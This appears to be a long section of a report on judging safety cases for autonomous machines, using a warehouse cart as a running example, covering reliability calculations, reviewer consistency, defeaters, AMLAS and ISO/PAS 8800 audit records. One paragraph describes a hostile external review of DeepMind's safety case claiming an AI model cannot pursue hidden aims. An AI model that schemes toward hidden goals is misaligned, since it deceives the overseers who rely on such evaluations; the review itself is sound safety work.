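BMW's framework avoids the approval trap by measuring the reliability of the car's parts and calculating the reliability of the whole. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with three sensors, of which two must detect a pedestrian before the car brakes. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. A cautious estimate, which adds one to the misses and two to the encounters, gives miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the car as a whole would take around 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, about 100 times as many encounters.

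All of that saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. If a pallet hides a crouching worker from all three of the cart's sensors once in 10,000 encounters, the true failure rate is about ten times the calculated one, and there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 trials would not include a single such case. Werling and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend different types of sensor trained on separate data, with separate estimates for any common cause that engineers can identify. The model will still omit common causes that nobody thought of.

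Small errors matter too. A later example in the framework gives 1/1002 as 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³. The formula multiplies the miss rates in pairs, so using the printed figures would make the car look a hundred times safer.

Next, a stochastic simulation draws random values for speeds, detection distances and errors, works out whether the car hits something and how fast, and estimates the chance of injury. In one example, where something partly blocks the car's lane, the simulation uses 100,000 draws and estimates that 5.6 in 100,000 occurrences lead to a severe or fatal injury. The situation arises once in 50 hours, so the rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about seven times the total for human drivers in the same example. The engineers then check which inputs affect the risk most, find that it is the car's speed, and limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic in the next lane.

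The figures are illustrative, but the example shows how engineers can use the method to find out what to change before anyone is hurt. The result has a margin of error of about 20 per cent either way, which covers only random sampling error and not the possibility that the model is wrong.

The framework contributed to the approval of a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Warehouse carts move more slowly, but the people around them walk in every direction and crouch behind things. A cart maker also can't learn how often people do this from a fleet of customers' ordinary cars, as a carmaker can.

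### Three drives through Berlin

In Germany, a driverless vehicle needs a type approval and then a separate approval for the area where it will operate. Independent experts may assess a drive in real traffic for the second approval. In June 2026 the German inspection companies tried out a method for this assessment on EDGAR, a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich.

TÜV-Verband's *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026) describes a plan to rehearse the approval of a fictitious operating area. An earlier rehearsal had left out the drive because no vehicle was available. The university mapped the route in advance, and the inspectors chose measuring equipment and worked out criteria for each driving task. EDGAR then drove the route across Berlin three times, a distance of about 5 km each time according to Express's *Jetzt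 kommt der „Gamechanger“* (2026). Three inspection teams rode along and judged it independently.

All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* (2026) reports that, in preliminary results, EDGAR drove safely and reliably and the equipment proved practical. The article gives no scores and does not report how far the three teams agreed. Their agreement would have been the most interesting result, because the trial was mainly a test of the method, and a method is not ready for use if it leads each team to a different verdict.

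The trial provides little evidence about the vehicle. Fifteen kilometres without a serious mistake would support only a claim of at most one serious mistake per 5 km, and three trips along one mapped route are hardly independent. A safety driver was on board, and TÜV-Verband excluded technical supervision, the people and systems that a driverless service would need to monitor the vehicle and step in. A drive like this cannot show how often the vehicle would injure someone, though it can reveal that a vehicle misreads the local traffic lights.

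### A humanoid on the test bench

The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (2026) has developed a six-part benchmark for humanoid robots that covers basic capabilities, complex capabilities such as climbing stairs, suitability for cleanrooms, functional safety, cybersecurity and energy use. The first robot it tested on all six parts was a Unitree G1, the model that Ding and colleagues used for their safety stop.

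The robot kept its balance well and might be clean enough for some cleanrooms. Its battery lasted 1 hour 49 minutes of mixed standing and walking. The institute also found a Bluetooth flaw, since repaired, that let an attacker take complete control of the robot. The collision results matter most for anyone working beside it. In the test described in Fraunhofer IPA's German safety guide, *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), the robot, which is 1.32 m tall and weighs 35 kg, walked into a force sensor at about 1 m/s. The average peak force was about 530 N when it struck with its belly and 510 N with its chest. For comparison, the guide lists ISO 10218-2 pain thresholds of 220 N for a person's abdomen, 280 N for a hand and 440 N for a thigh or knee.

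A downward blow with the robot's hand produced about 190 N at normal speed and about 500 N when the movement took half as long. A software update that made the arm faster could therefore turn a tolerable knock into a painful one.

The averages come from as few as three attempts each, so they are weak evidence about the worst case. The sensor's spring was also much stiffer than a human abdomen, which would probably receive less force. A larger omission is that the tests measure what happens when the robot hits someone, but not how often it will. The benchmark includes obstacle detection and behaviour during failures, which are relevant to collision frequency, but Fraunhofer IPA published no results for either in its announcement.

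### "As safe as a human"

Developers often propose deciding whether a system is safe enough by comparing it with people. Road-vehicle engineers call this criterion a positive risk balance, meaning that using the automated system should reduce risk on average. Werling and colleagues formalize it by requiring that, for each of light, severe and fatal injuries, the system's hourly rate multiplied by a safety factor greater than one be lower than the rate for human drivers. They exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

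For road vehicles, the human accident rate comes from national statistics. The emergency-braking example in ISO 21448 divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. A warehouse operator may have only its own accident records. Suppose it has run 200 forklifts for 2,000 hours each and recorded two injured pedestrians. The best estimate is one injury per 200,000 hours, but with only two events, the 95 per cent range runs from about 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. To support a claim that the fleet of 1,000 carts is as safe as human drivers, the operator would need 12 event-free days if the human rate is at the top of that range, and a year if it is at the bottom.

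The comparison can still work if the developer defines it before collecting any data. An assessor can test a claim such as "No more injuries to pedestrians per pallet moved than forklifts cause at sites of this type, judged against the low end of the range." The test would need pooled records from many sites that define an injury the same way. The developer would also have to say which collisions count, depending on who was at fault. If the cart's maker could exclude collisions with workers who broke a rule against crouching, the carts might look safe only because those collisions were left out.

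In a home, it is unclear which human should be the baseline for a robot's safety. A person emptying the dishwasher mostly risks cutting their own fingers, whereas a robot doing it could fall on a child. Averaging the injuries would let fewer cuts to the resident offset an injury to the child, and few parents would accept that as a safety standard.

An absolute limit makes more sense there. Fraunhofer IFF's *Robots*, on people who work alongside robots, reports that accident insurers, users and manufacturers agree that contact may cause no more than a harmless minor injury, such as slight swelling, even after a technical fault or human error. An assessor can apply this limit without knowing how often people hurt each other in kitchens, although figures meant for adult workers may be too high for a child. Testing can show on the first day that a robot fails, for example if it strikes a hand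 with 500 N when the pain threshold is 280 N.

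## Whether a reviewer can tell a sound safety case from a persuasive one

No test of a safety argument gives every reviewer the same result, so a reviewer has to read the argument and decide whether its reasons are good enough. Supporters of structured argument depend most on that decision, because UL 4600 and SACE leave much to the developer's judgement and expect a reviewer to object when that judgement is poor. Engineers who prefer fixed requirements would rather have a committee settle most such questions in advance. They worry that a reviewer may be unable to tell a good argument from a well-written one.

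### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to other evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts this confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be dangerous.

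The difference could easily affect the cart's trials. A team trying to show that the detector sees crouching workers might stop after twenty successful attempts, while a team trying to find a crouching worker the detector misses would keep moving the pallet and changing the overalls. The first team would write the more reassuring report, even if both teams were honest.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) notes that certifiers usually ask whether a system reduces the risk of particular losses to an acceptable level, but differ greatly in how they decide and what evidence they want. She also worries that certifiers reviewing a safety case may adopt the developer's way of thinking when they should be acting as opponents.

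Some safety engineers think she exaggerates. On a mailing list for specialists, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer from it too. A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation assessors and to assessors who require safety cases, and that both groups seem to work the same way. This is a fair challenge to the idea that the format causes the bias, but it rests on one person's experience of colleagues he respects, and biased assessors might not look biased to a colleague.

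Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. If that is right, much depends on whether the reviewer can detect it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft exploded over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

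*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes how the Nimrod's safety case was produced. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. The ministry signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 per cent of the risks were still open or not properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not deal with the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

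The Nimrod crash is strong evidence that a bad safety case can pass review, but weaker evidence that such a case would fool a careful reviewer. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the ministry's project team failed to read the manufacturer's reports carefully or to appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. A reviewer who counted the open risks could have asked why the ministry was about to sign.

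Haddon-Cave's wider criticisms of military safety cases come closer to Leveson's. He found that they were written to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of to examine why hazards might make it unsafe, and that auditors tended to check process rather than substance. He also described GSN diagrams several yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had also heard that auditors followed paper trails when they should have been checking what happened on the ground.

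Critics and supporters of safety cases draw different lessons from Nimrod. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites it when describing a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", make them much shorter, and give front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. His December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

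The advice about operators is probably the most useful for the cart. An order picker could quickly tell the maker that people crouch in the aisles to read the labels on the bottom shelf.

### Two reviewers, three safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published safety cases for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) to find out how common bad reasoning is. Two of the researchers independently read each case and marked every step they thought faulty, then compared notes and agreed on which steps were faulty.

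| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Distinct faults | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Some of the faults mattered. In the first case, four statements were meant to show that the flight-crew training design was valid, but three established only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The second case based its claim that the whole airspace was safe on each region being safe, and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to the next region. The cart's maker would make the same mistake by arguing that each room is safe and forgetting the automated doors between them.

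The two reviewers found mostly different faults in the first case. Of the 29 faults, 15 were instances of one bad inference, which reviewer B marked every time and reviewer A stopped marking after the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 15 faults, of which A found 12 and B found 4, with only one in common. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a greater variety because he had more training in logic.

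The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many faults both reviewers missed. If they searched independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the 4 shared faults in the second case would imply about 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 faults in total, including 6 that neither noticed. Two people and three documents are far too few for a reliable estimate. The reviewers also weren't experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, and they were judging the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems. Still, these figures give an assessor some reason to doubt a clean report from a single reviewer.

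Greenwell and colleagues used this work and five general lists of fallacies to produce a list of 33 that reviewers can look for in safety arguments. They planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to see whether the list helps.

### Do safety cases work?

NASA commissioned Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) to study the broader question of whether safety cases work. Their report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, identifies seven claims that people make for safety cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, point out that the results rest entirely on interviews with practitioners and on published literature, which contained very little systematic testing.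 The study is therefore a good record of what people believe about safety cases, but it doesn't establish whether those beliefs are correct.

Habli and colleagues have strong reasons to defend safety cases, since they work at York, where much of the theory originated, and two of them helped to write SACE. They reject some criticisms, such as the idea that developers only write the safety case at the end. But they concede that confirmation bias is a credible concern and call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They add, reasonably, that hardly any safety activity has better evidence behind it.

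*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes the closest thing to a controlled experiment on reviewers, though it was designed for another purpose. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate conclusions on a five-point scale. The students were split into three groups of about ten, and each group worked on one type of argument. When students rated the same conclusion again, with the same ratings for its premises, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. A reviewer that inconsistent could rate the same argument strong once and adequate the next time. However, the students weren't professional assessors, and the arguments contained no planted errors for them to find.

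*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a hostile review of a safety case for software rather than a robot. The case was Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model lacks the ability to pursue hidden aims. The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They found, among other problems, that the tests observed behaviour in specific tasks, while the claim was about the absence of dangerous internal capabilities. Greenwell and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the flight-crew argument. The 2026 review applied the standards for a decision to deploy, which are stricter than those for research. It was also a single review of one case, with no comparison group of less hostile reviewers, so it cannot show how much the hostility helped.

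### Putting a number on confidence

If reviewers are inconsistent, an assessor might instead calculate confidence in a safety case from confidence in its claims. Suppose the cart's safety case needs twenty claims to be true, and the reviewer is 99 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all twenty hold is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one is wrong.

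Shared assumptions reduce confidence in the whole case further. Reviewers usually judge each claim as if the stated assumptions hold, and many of the cart's claims could depend on A1, that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s. If the reviewer is 90 per cent confident in A1, confidence in the whole case falls to 0.9 × 0.82, or about 0.74. Raising confidence in each of the twenty claims to 99.9 per cent would raise that figure only to 0.88. If someone runs, all twenty claims can fail together, however good the evidence for each.

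Researchers have proposed much more elaborate calculations. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve. Five use Bayesian networks, in which the analyst links claims by conditional probabilities. Six use methods that handle uncertainty separately from belief, and one takes a weighted average. For nine of the twelve, Graydon and Holloway found examples that gave implausible answers, mostly by making small changes to the proposers' own examples:

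- *Bad evidence disappears in the crowd.* In an argument about 21 hazards, they replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that mostly counted against the claim. The score for overall safety fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the method still accepted the system.
- *The way the analyst counts hazards changes the answer.* When they merged 19 of those hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.079 and the method rejected the system.
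- *An essential step hardly matters.* In another method, they cut confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Confidence that the system was safe went from 90 per cent to 86 per cent.
- *Paperwork counts as competence.* A third method scores a hazard log by asking, among other things, whether someone independent checked it and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long, well-documented record of incompetence could score very highly.

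For the cart, the first of these would let nineteen well-studied hazards make up for a failed brake test. No sensible engineer would accept that, but a manager who saw only the final score would not know the test had failed.

One reason to want a numerical measure of confidence is that regulators already accept less assurance where the risk is smaller, and it would help to know how much confidence they give up. Rushby (2017) notes, for example, that the aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for a much less critical level. Supporters of a method could also argue that it usually works and fails only in unusual cases. Graydon and Holloway accept that this is possible but want studies of typical analysts and typical arguments to support it. The proposers of one method offered a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the method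 would lead to more accurate assessments. However, the experts had just watched a presentation about the method, and nobody knows whether experts can judge accuracy that way.

The confidence scores also lack the data behind the failure rates in earlier calculations. A brake's failure rate can be estimated from thousands of brakes, but the 99 per cent assigned to a claim in a safety case is usually one person's opinion. Multiplying twenty such scores together gives a figure that is still based on opinion.

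### Writing down the doubts

Another group of researchers would have developers record their doubts instead of scoring them. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. In eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, confidence is supposed to grow as the team removes defeaters, and not simply as it collects more favourable evidence. The procedure is roughly this:

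1. State the claim and the evidence for it.
2. Ask how the claim could be false, how the evidence could be wrong, and how the claim could be false even if the evidence is right.
3. For each doubt, find evidence that removes it, or change the robot or the claim.
4. Record any doubts that remain, and decide whether the robot is acceptable with them.

Assurance 2.0 combines defeaters with stricter rules for the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) of the consultancy Adelard, applies it to robots and vehicles with learned components. Its templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, run-time monitors, learned sensors and later changes to the system. The developer builds each argument from five permitted kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or making it more precise, and must justify each step with a "side claim".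 If the cart's maker splits "the cart is safe in the warehouse" into one claim per room, the maker would have to explain in the side claim why nothing dangerous happens between rooms, such as in the doorways.

The templates also include a pattern for doubt. The developer starts with a claim and a level of confidence in it, lists the defeaters, assesses how much doubt they add, and states the confidence that is left. A side claim must justify how the developer combined them. Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to calculate the remaining confidence is still "very much a research topic". Often the team works on the defeaters until it judges that none of them matters much, and then calls the confidence adequate.

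### A defeater for the crouching worker

For G2, the claim that the cart detects people at 4 m or more, a team using defeaters might write down these three:

| Defeater | What it attacks | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a worker crouching beside a pallet | The claim | Repeat the trials with crouching people in dark overalls, partly hidden |
| The trials used only two crouching people, both in bright clothing | The step from evidence to claim | Recruit more people and vary their clothing |
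| The report describes last month's software | The evidence | Repeat the trials on the current version |

Suppose the new trials show that the detector finds crouching workers in dark overalls only within 2.5 m. Then G2 is false as written. But the cart may still be safe, because it needs only 1.6 m to stop and a crouching person is not walking towards it. The team could split G2 into two claims, with 4 m for people walking and 2.5 m for people crouching.

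This raises a new defeater, that the worker might get up. If she takes a second to stand, she has 0.3 s left to walk before the cart stops. She covers 0.45 m, bringing the distance the cart needs to 2.05 m, so it stops in time. If she steps forward as she rises, the cart needs the full 3.55 m and hits her. The team could film people getting up, or limit the cart to 1.4 m/s beside pallets. At that speed, 2.41 m is enough even if someone starts walking immediately.

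A good engineer could do all of this without defeaters. Defeaters let a reviewer see which doubts the team considered and why it dropped each one, whereas the original G2 contained only a test report and a tick.

The developer normally writes the list of doubts, or defeaters, which is a weakness. Eliminative argumentation can express progress as a count, such as nine doubts removed out of ten. A team that thinks of two weak doubts and removes both would then score better than a more imaginative team that thinks of ten and removes nine. Bloomfield and colleagues sensibly held two workshops where government staff and outside experts could suggest defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters in a way that reviewers could use as a prompt, though like any checklist it will help least with new hazards.

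### A traceable argument can be wrong

Reviewers are much more reliable at the tracing an auditable safety case requires than at judging whether the case is sound. If two auditors disagree about the software version in the cart's detection report, a third can settle it in minutes.

Checking the judgement in a safety case is different from following its links. Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers had the arguments in front of them, yet each found mostly different faults. An outside reviewer also knows less than the developer, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that a safety case's authors may assume the reviewer shares their background knowledge of the system. A reviewer who has never visited the warehouse may not realise that people there have a reason to crouch. Following the links also won't reveal hazards that the developer left out.

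A developer who calls a method auditable has therefore usually shown that its arguments are traceable. Traceability makes arguments easier to check, but it would be a mistake to assume that reviewers will catch bad reasoning, especially now that language models can quickly draft a fluent safety case. Before claiming that reviewers will catch it, an assessor should measure how many planted errors they find.

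### An experiment on reviewers

Machine-learning researchers have already built a similar test. *Tampered ML* (2026) takes the design of a published experiment, inserts one realistic flaw, and tests whether AI models can detect it. Human reviewers check the flaws by comparing both versions side by side and choosing the sounder one. They are then told what the flaw was and say whether it was fair and consequential.

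For safety cases, researchers could write several small ones for robots like the cart and plant ten faults among them, such as an irrelevant test report, a false shared assumption and a missing door. They would leave some cases alone, to catch reviewers who simply object to everything. They would then assign professional assessors at random to three groups:

- The first reads the safety case and decides whether to accept it.
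- The second reads the same case with instructions to show that the robot is dangerous, and has to write defeaters.
- The third receives the same evidence without the argument, along with a fixed checklist.

The study need not be very large. Each group needs about 93 independent judgements to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50 per cent from one of 70 per cent. One person's judgements are not fully independent, but 26 assessors per group, with ten faults each, would be enough if the correlation between a person's judgements is about 0.2. Three groups of that size would require 78 people.

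If the third group caught the most faults, Leveson's suspicion of the written argument would look justified. If the second group did best, the argument would be useful, but reviewers would need different instructions, which are easy to provide. If the first group did as well as the second and better than the third, supporters of safety cases would have the evidence they lack.

The experiment would not test the half of Leveson's objection that concerns the people who write safety cases. Testing that would take a second study, in which some teams argue that the cart is safe, others look for ways it could hurt someone, and the researchers compare the hazards each team finds. Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay to do the safety work on a real project twice, so a small invented robot is probably the only affordable subject.

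Planted faults are also limited, because they measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026). Researchers could partly address this by using faults that came to light only after real accidents, with the details disguised. Nimrod would be a poor choice because most safety assessors would quickly recognise it.

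## What evidence a development pipeline must keep for auditors

Reviewers can challenge a safety argument only if the developer has kept the records behind it. Suppose an auditor visits the cart's maker eight months after the release of software version 5.2, and two of the engineers who approved it have left. The auditor should still be able to work out from the records why the engineers judged that version safe.

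For conventional software, the source code and build settings are usually enough to recreate a release. Recreating a trained detector also requires the pictures, labels, training settings and the model from which training started. Werling and colleagues observe that the safety focus moves from the implementation to the data and tools. If the maker deletes the pictures, nobody can rebuild the detector or check whether its training included any crouching workers.

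| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Hazard log | Which dangers the team knew about, and what it did about each |
| Requirements | What the detector had to achieve, and which hazard each requirement controls |
| Dataset versions and labelling records | Where the pictures came from, who labelled them and how they settled disagreements |
| Training configuration | Whether someone could repeat the training run |
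| Model and software identifiers | Whether the carts are running the version that the team tested |
| Test results | What passed, what failed and under which conditions |
| Tool qualification | Why the team trusted its labelling, training and simulation tools |
| Review decisions | Who accepted the evidence, and why |
| Known defects | What the team knew was wrong when it released the software |
| Field reports | Whether experience since the release contradicts the safety case |

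A cryptographic hash identifies a file more reliably than its name does, because two different files can both be called "detector_final". The hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Within minutes, an auditor can calculate the hash of the model on a cart and compare it with the one in the test report.

Labelling records matter to auditors because the way labels are decided can affect a model's error rate. York's AMLAS guidance cites a study of retinal scans in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists discussed each label than when they took a majority vote.

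### What each stage of AMLAS leaves behind

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work on a learned component into six stages and give every artefact a letter, from A to HH. Of the 34 artefacts, six are blank argument patterns and six are the completed arguments, one for each stage. Five more are descriptions, requirements and scenarios that the team needs as inputs. These are the other 17:

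| Stage | What the team does | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the robot's safety requirements the component must meet | Allocated safety requirements (E) |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns them into measurable performance and robustness | Machine-learning safety requirements (H), validation results (J) |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements (L) and justification (M), development data (N), internal test data (O), verification data (P), data generation log (Q), validation results (S) |
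| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | Development log (U), model (V), internal test results (X) |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have not seen, or proves properties of it | Verification results (Z), verification log (AA) |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the robot and tests them together | Erroneous behaviour log (DD), integration test results (FF) |

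The logs are probably the most useful to an auditor because they contain the team's reasons. In the development log, for example, the team has to justify its choice of model. If the cart's team scored candidates with a formula that treats a needless stop and a missed person as equally bad, it may have picked a detector that rarely stops the cart for boxes but misses more people. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) found in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that such a formula contains essential trade-offs that the whole team needs to agree on.

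AMLAS also requires the team to hide the verification data from the model's developers, so that they cannot fit the model to it. The people who collect this data should try to make the model fail, and the verification log has to document how they kept the data from the developers.

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system in a simulator and published the software and the safety case. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use by people who had not written the guidance. The safety case was large even though the operating domain was minimal. Their work is good evidence that outsiders can follow AMLAS, but they did not have to deliver the system to a customer.

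The guidance has gaps that matter for the cart. It assumes the safety requirements allocated to the component are correct, and it does not develop the argument that the test platform resembles the real robot. It also concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the guidance to models that learn by trial and error, using a goods-delivery vehicle as the example, but leaves evidence from training in simulation to future work. A smaller problem is that AMLAS uses some of its reference letters inconsistently. At one point it labels the selected model M, the letter for the data justification report, so a developer who copied the references would link to the wrong item.

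### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), covers AI in series-production road vehicles. The cart's maker could borrow from it but is not obliged to. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) illustrates many of its requirements with a road-sign detector.

Its main addition on data is that the team must analyse the dataset as a possible source of danger. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) suggests applying HAZOP guidewords to the dataset. The guideword "no" might reveal that it has no pedestrians at night, and for the cart, "less" might reveal that it has far fewer crouching people than standing ones. The team then writes dataset requirements to prevent or reduce each problem, and must be able to trace these requirements to the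 safety requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800 also requires a list of the AI system's known insufficiencies and the conditions in which they occur. If the system fails to meet a safety requirement, the team must tell the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle. For example, the engineers who set the cart's speed need to know if its detector misses dark overalls beyond 2.5 m.

AMLAS requires monitoring in operation and repeating the deployment stage for every update, but it refers readers to other sources for much of the detail. An entire clause of ISO/PAS 8800 covers operation, including field data, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and retraining. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to operation.

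Hawkins's example also shows how an auditor can test a data requirement with simple arithmetic. The requirement is for samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscuration and damage. The listed values give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes of sign, which is more than the roughly 52,000 images in the original dataset. Some combinations may not be viable, and the team adds synthetic images, but an auditor would want to see the list of combinations that the team ruled out.

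ISO moved ISO PAS 8800 to the "to be revised" stage in February 2026, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a project, started in June, on applying it.

### One retraining, from field report to approval

Suppose a supervisor stops a cart that is heading for a worker crouching beside a pallet. The maker retrains the detector and releases version 5.2. Its records, invented here for illustration, contain this trace:

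| Link | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| Field report | Date, aisle, software version 5.1, and video of the cart failing to slow down |
| Hazard | "Cart moves towards a person it has not detected", with crouching as a new cause and a temporary limit of 1.4 m/s beside pallets |
| Requirement | Detect a crouching person, up to half hidden, at 4 m in at least 99% of approaches |
| New data | 300 filmed approaches to crouching people, giving 15,000 labelled pictures |
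| Training run | Code version, settings, random seed, starting model and hash of the new detector |
| Test | Detection at 4 m in all 300 approaches, and 10,000 simulated approaches without a collision |
| Revised claim | G2 now covers crouching people at 4 m, so the maker can lift the speed limit |
| Approval | Safety manager's signature, with a waiver for poor results in the dimmest aisle |

An auditor who opened the files behind each row would find three breaks in the evidence, even though everything seems to fit. By the rule of three, 300 independent approaches without a miss support a miss rate of at most 1 per cent.

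*Test data leaked into training.* The team filmed each approach for five seconds at ten pictures a second, then randomly assigned 80 per cent of the pictures to training and the rest to testing. The chance that all 50 pictures of an approach went into the same set is about 1 in 70,000. The detector therefore almost certainly trained on pictures of every approach in the test, some taken a tenth of a second before or after the test pictures.

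Comparing ordinary hashes would not reveal this, because no two pictures are identical. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a check that uses perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar-looking pictures. It is simpler to record which filming session each picture came from and avoid splitting a session between training and test data. But different sessions can still be too alike. Two well-known driving datasets include the same places in their training and test data, and Abbaspour and colleagues report that mapping models performed significantly worse when researchers separated the locations. The cart's test should use different people on different days, preferably in another building.

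This break removes the main support for the revised claim, so the maker should restore the speed limit until it has filmed a new test.

The test report names the simulator but not its version or settings. The maker updated the simulator twice that spring, and one update changed how dark cloth looks under warehouse lights. Nobody can tell whether the 10,000 approaches used the simulator from before or after that change. If the maker still has both versions, it can easily repeat the runs.

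AMLAS mentions recording a simulator's configuration only in an explanatory note, so the recording is not required. However, AMLAS does require the team to demonstrate enough confidence that the simulator represents the real environment, which is hard to do if the simulator's version is unknown.

*The waiver has no owner.* The waiver in the release record covers the poor results in the dimmest aisle "until 5.3" and is signed "safety team". It gives no reason and assigns nobody to fix the problem. Version 5.3 has since come out with the waiver still open. A usable waiver would name a person, give a reason and an end date, and set a temporary safeguard, such as keeping the lower speed limit in that aisle.

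### What a clean sample proves

A large safety case might contain 2,000 traces like this one. If checking each takes half a day, no auditor will check them all. If an auditor checks 30 at random and finds no breaks, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the break rate is below about 10 per cent, which still allows nearly 200 broken traces. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take a sample of almost 300, again with no breaks.

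A random sample is also likely to miss rare breaks. If two of the 2,000 traces are broken, a sample of 30 will miss both 97 per cent of the time. The auditor should check every trace that supports a claim someone's life depends on, and sample the rest. One break in the sample raises the bound to about 15 per cent, but its cause matters more than the new figure. For example, a script that split one dataset wrongly has probably split others wrongly too.

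The auditor, not the developer, should choose the sample and should start some traces from field reports. A near-miss report that nobody followed up has no claim linked to it, so an auditor who starts only from claims will miss it.

An auditor could not tell from even 2,000 perfect traces whether the safety targets were right. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the company has already turned an acceptable level of risk for the vehicle into targets for the AI component. In their view, the existing standards do not achieve this for level 3 cars.

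Published examples show that a tidy trace can easily contain an odd target. One dataset requirement in Abbaspour and colleagues allows at most 70 per cent of a pedestrian to be hidden, so a picture with 70.1 per cent hidden fails. A cart maker who copied this rule could pass the audit with a dataset that excluded the hardest pictures, such as one of a worker with only a shoulder showing above a pallet.

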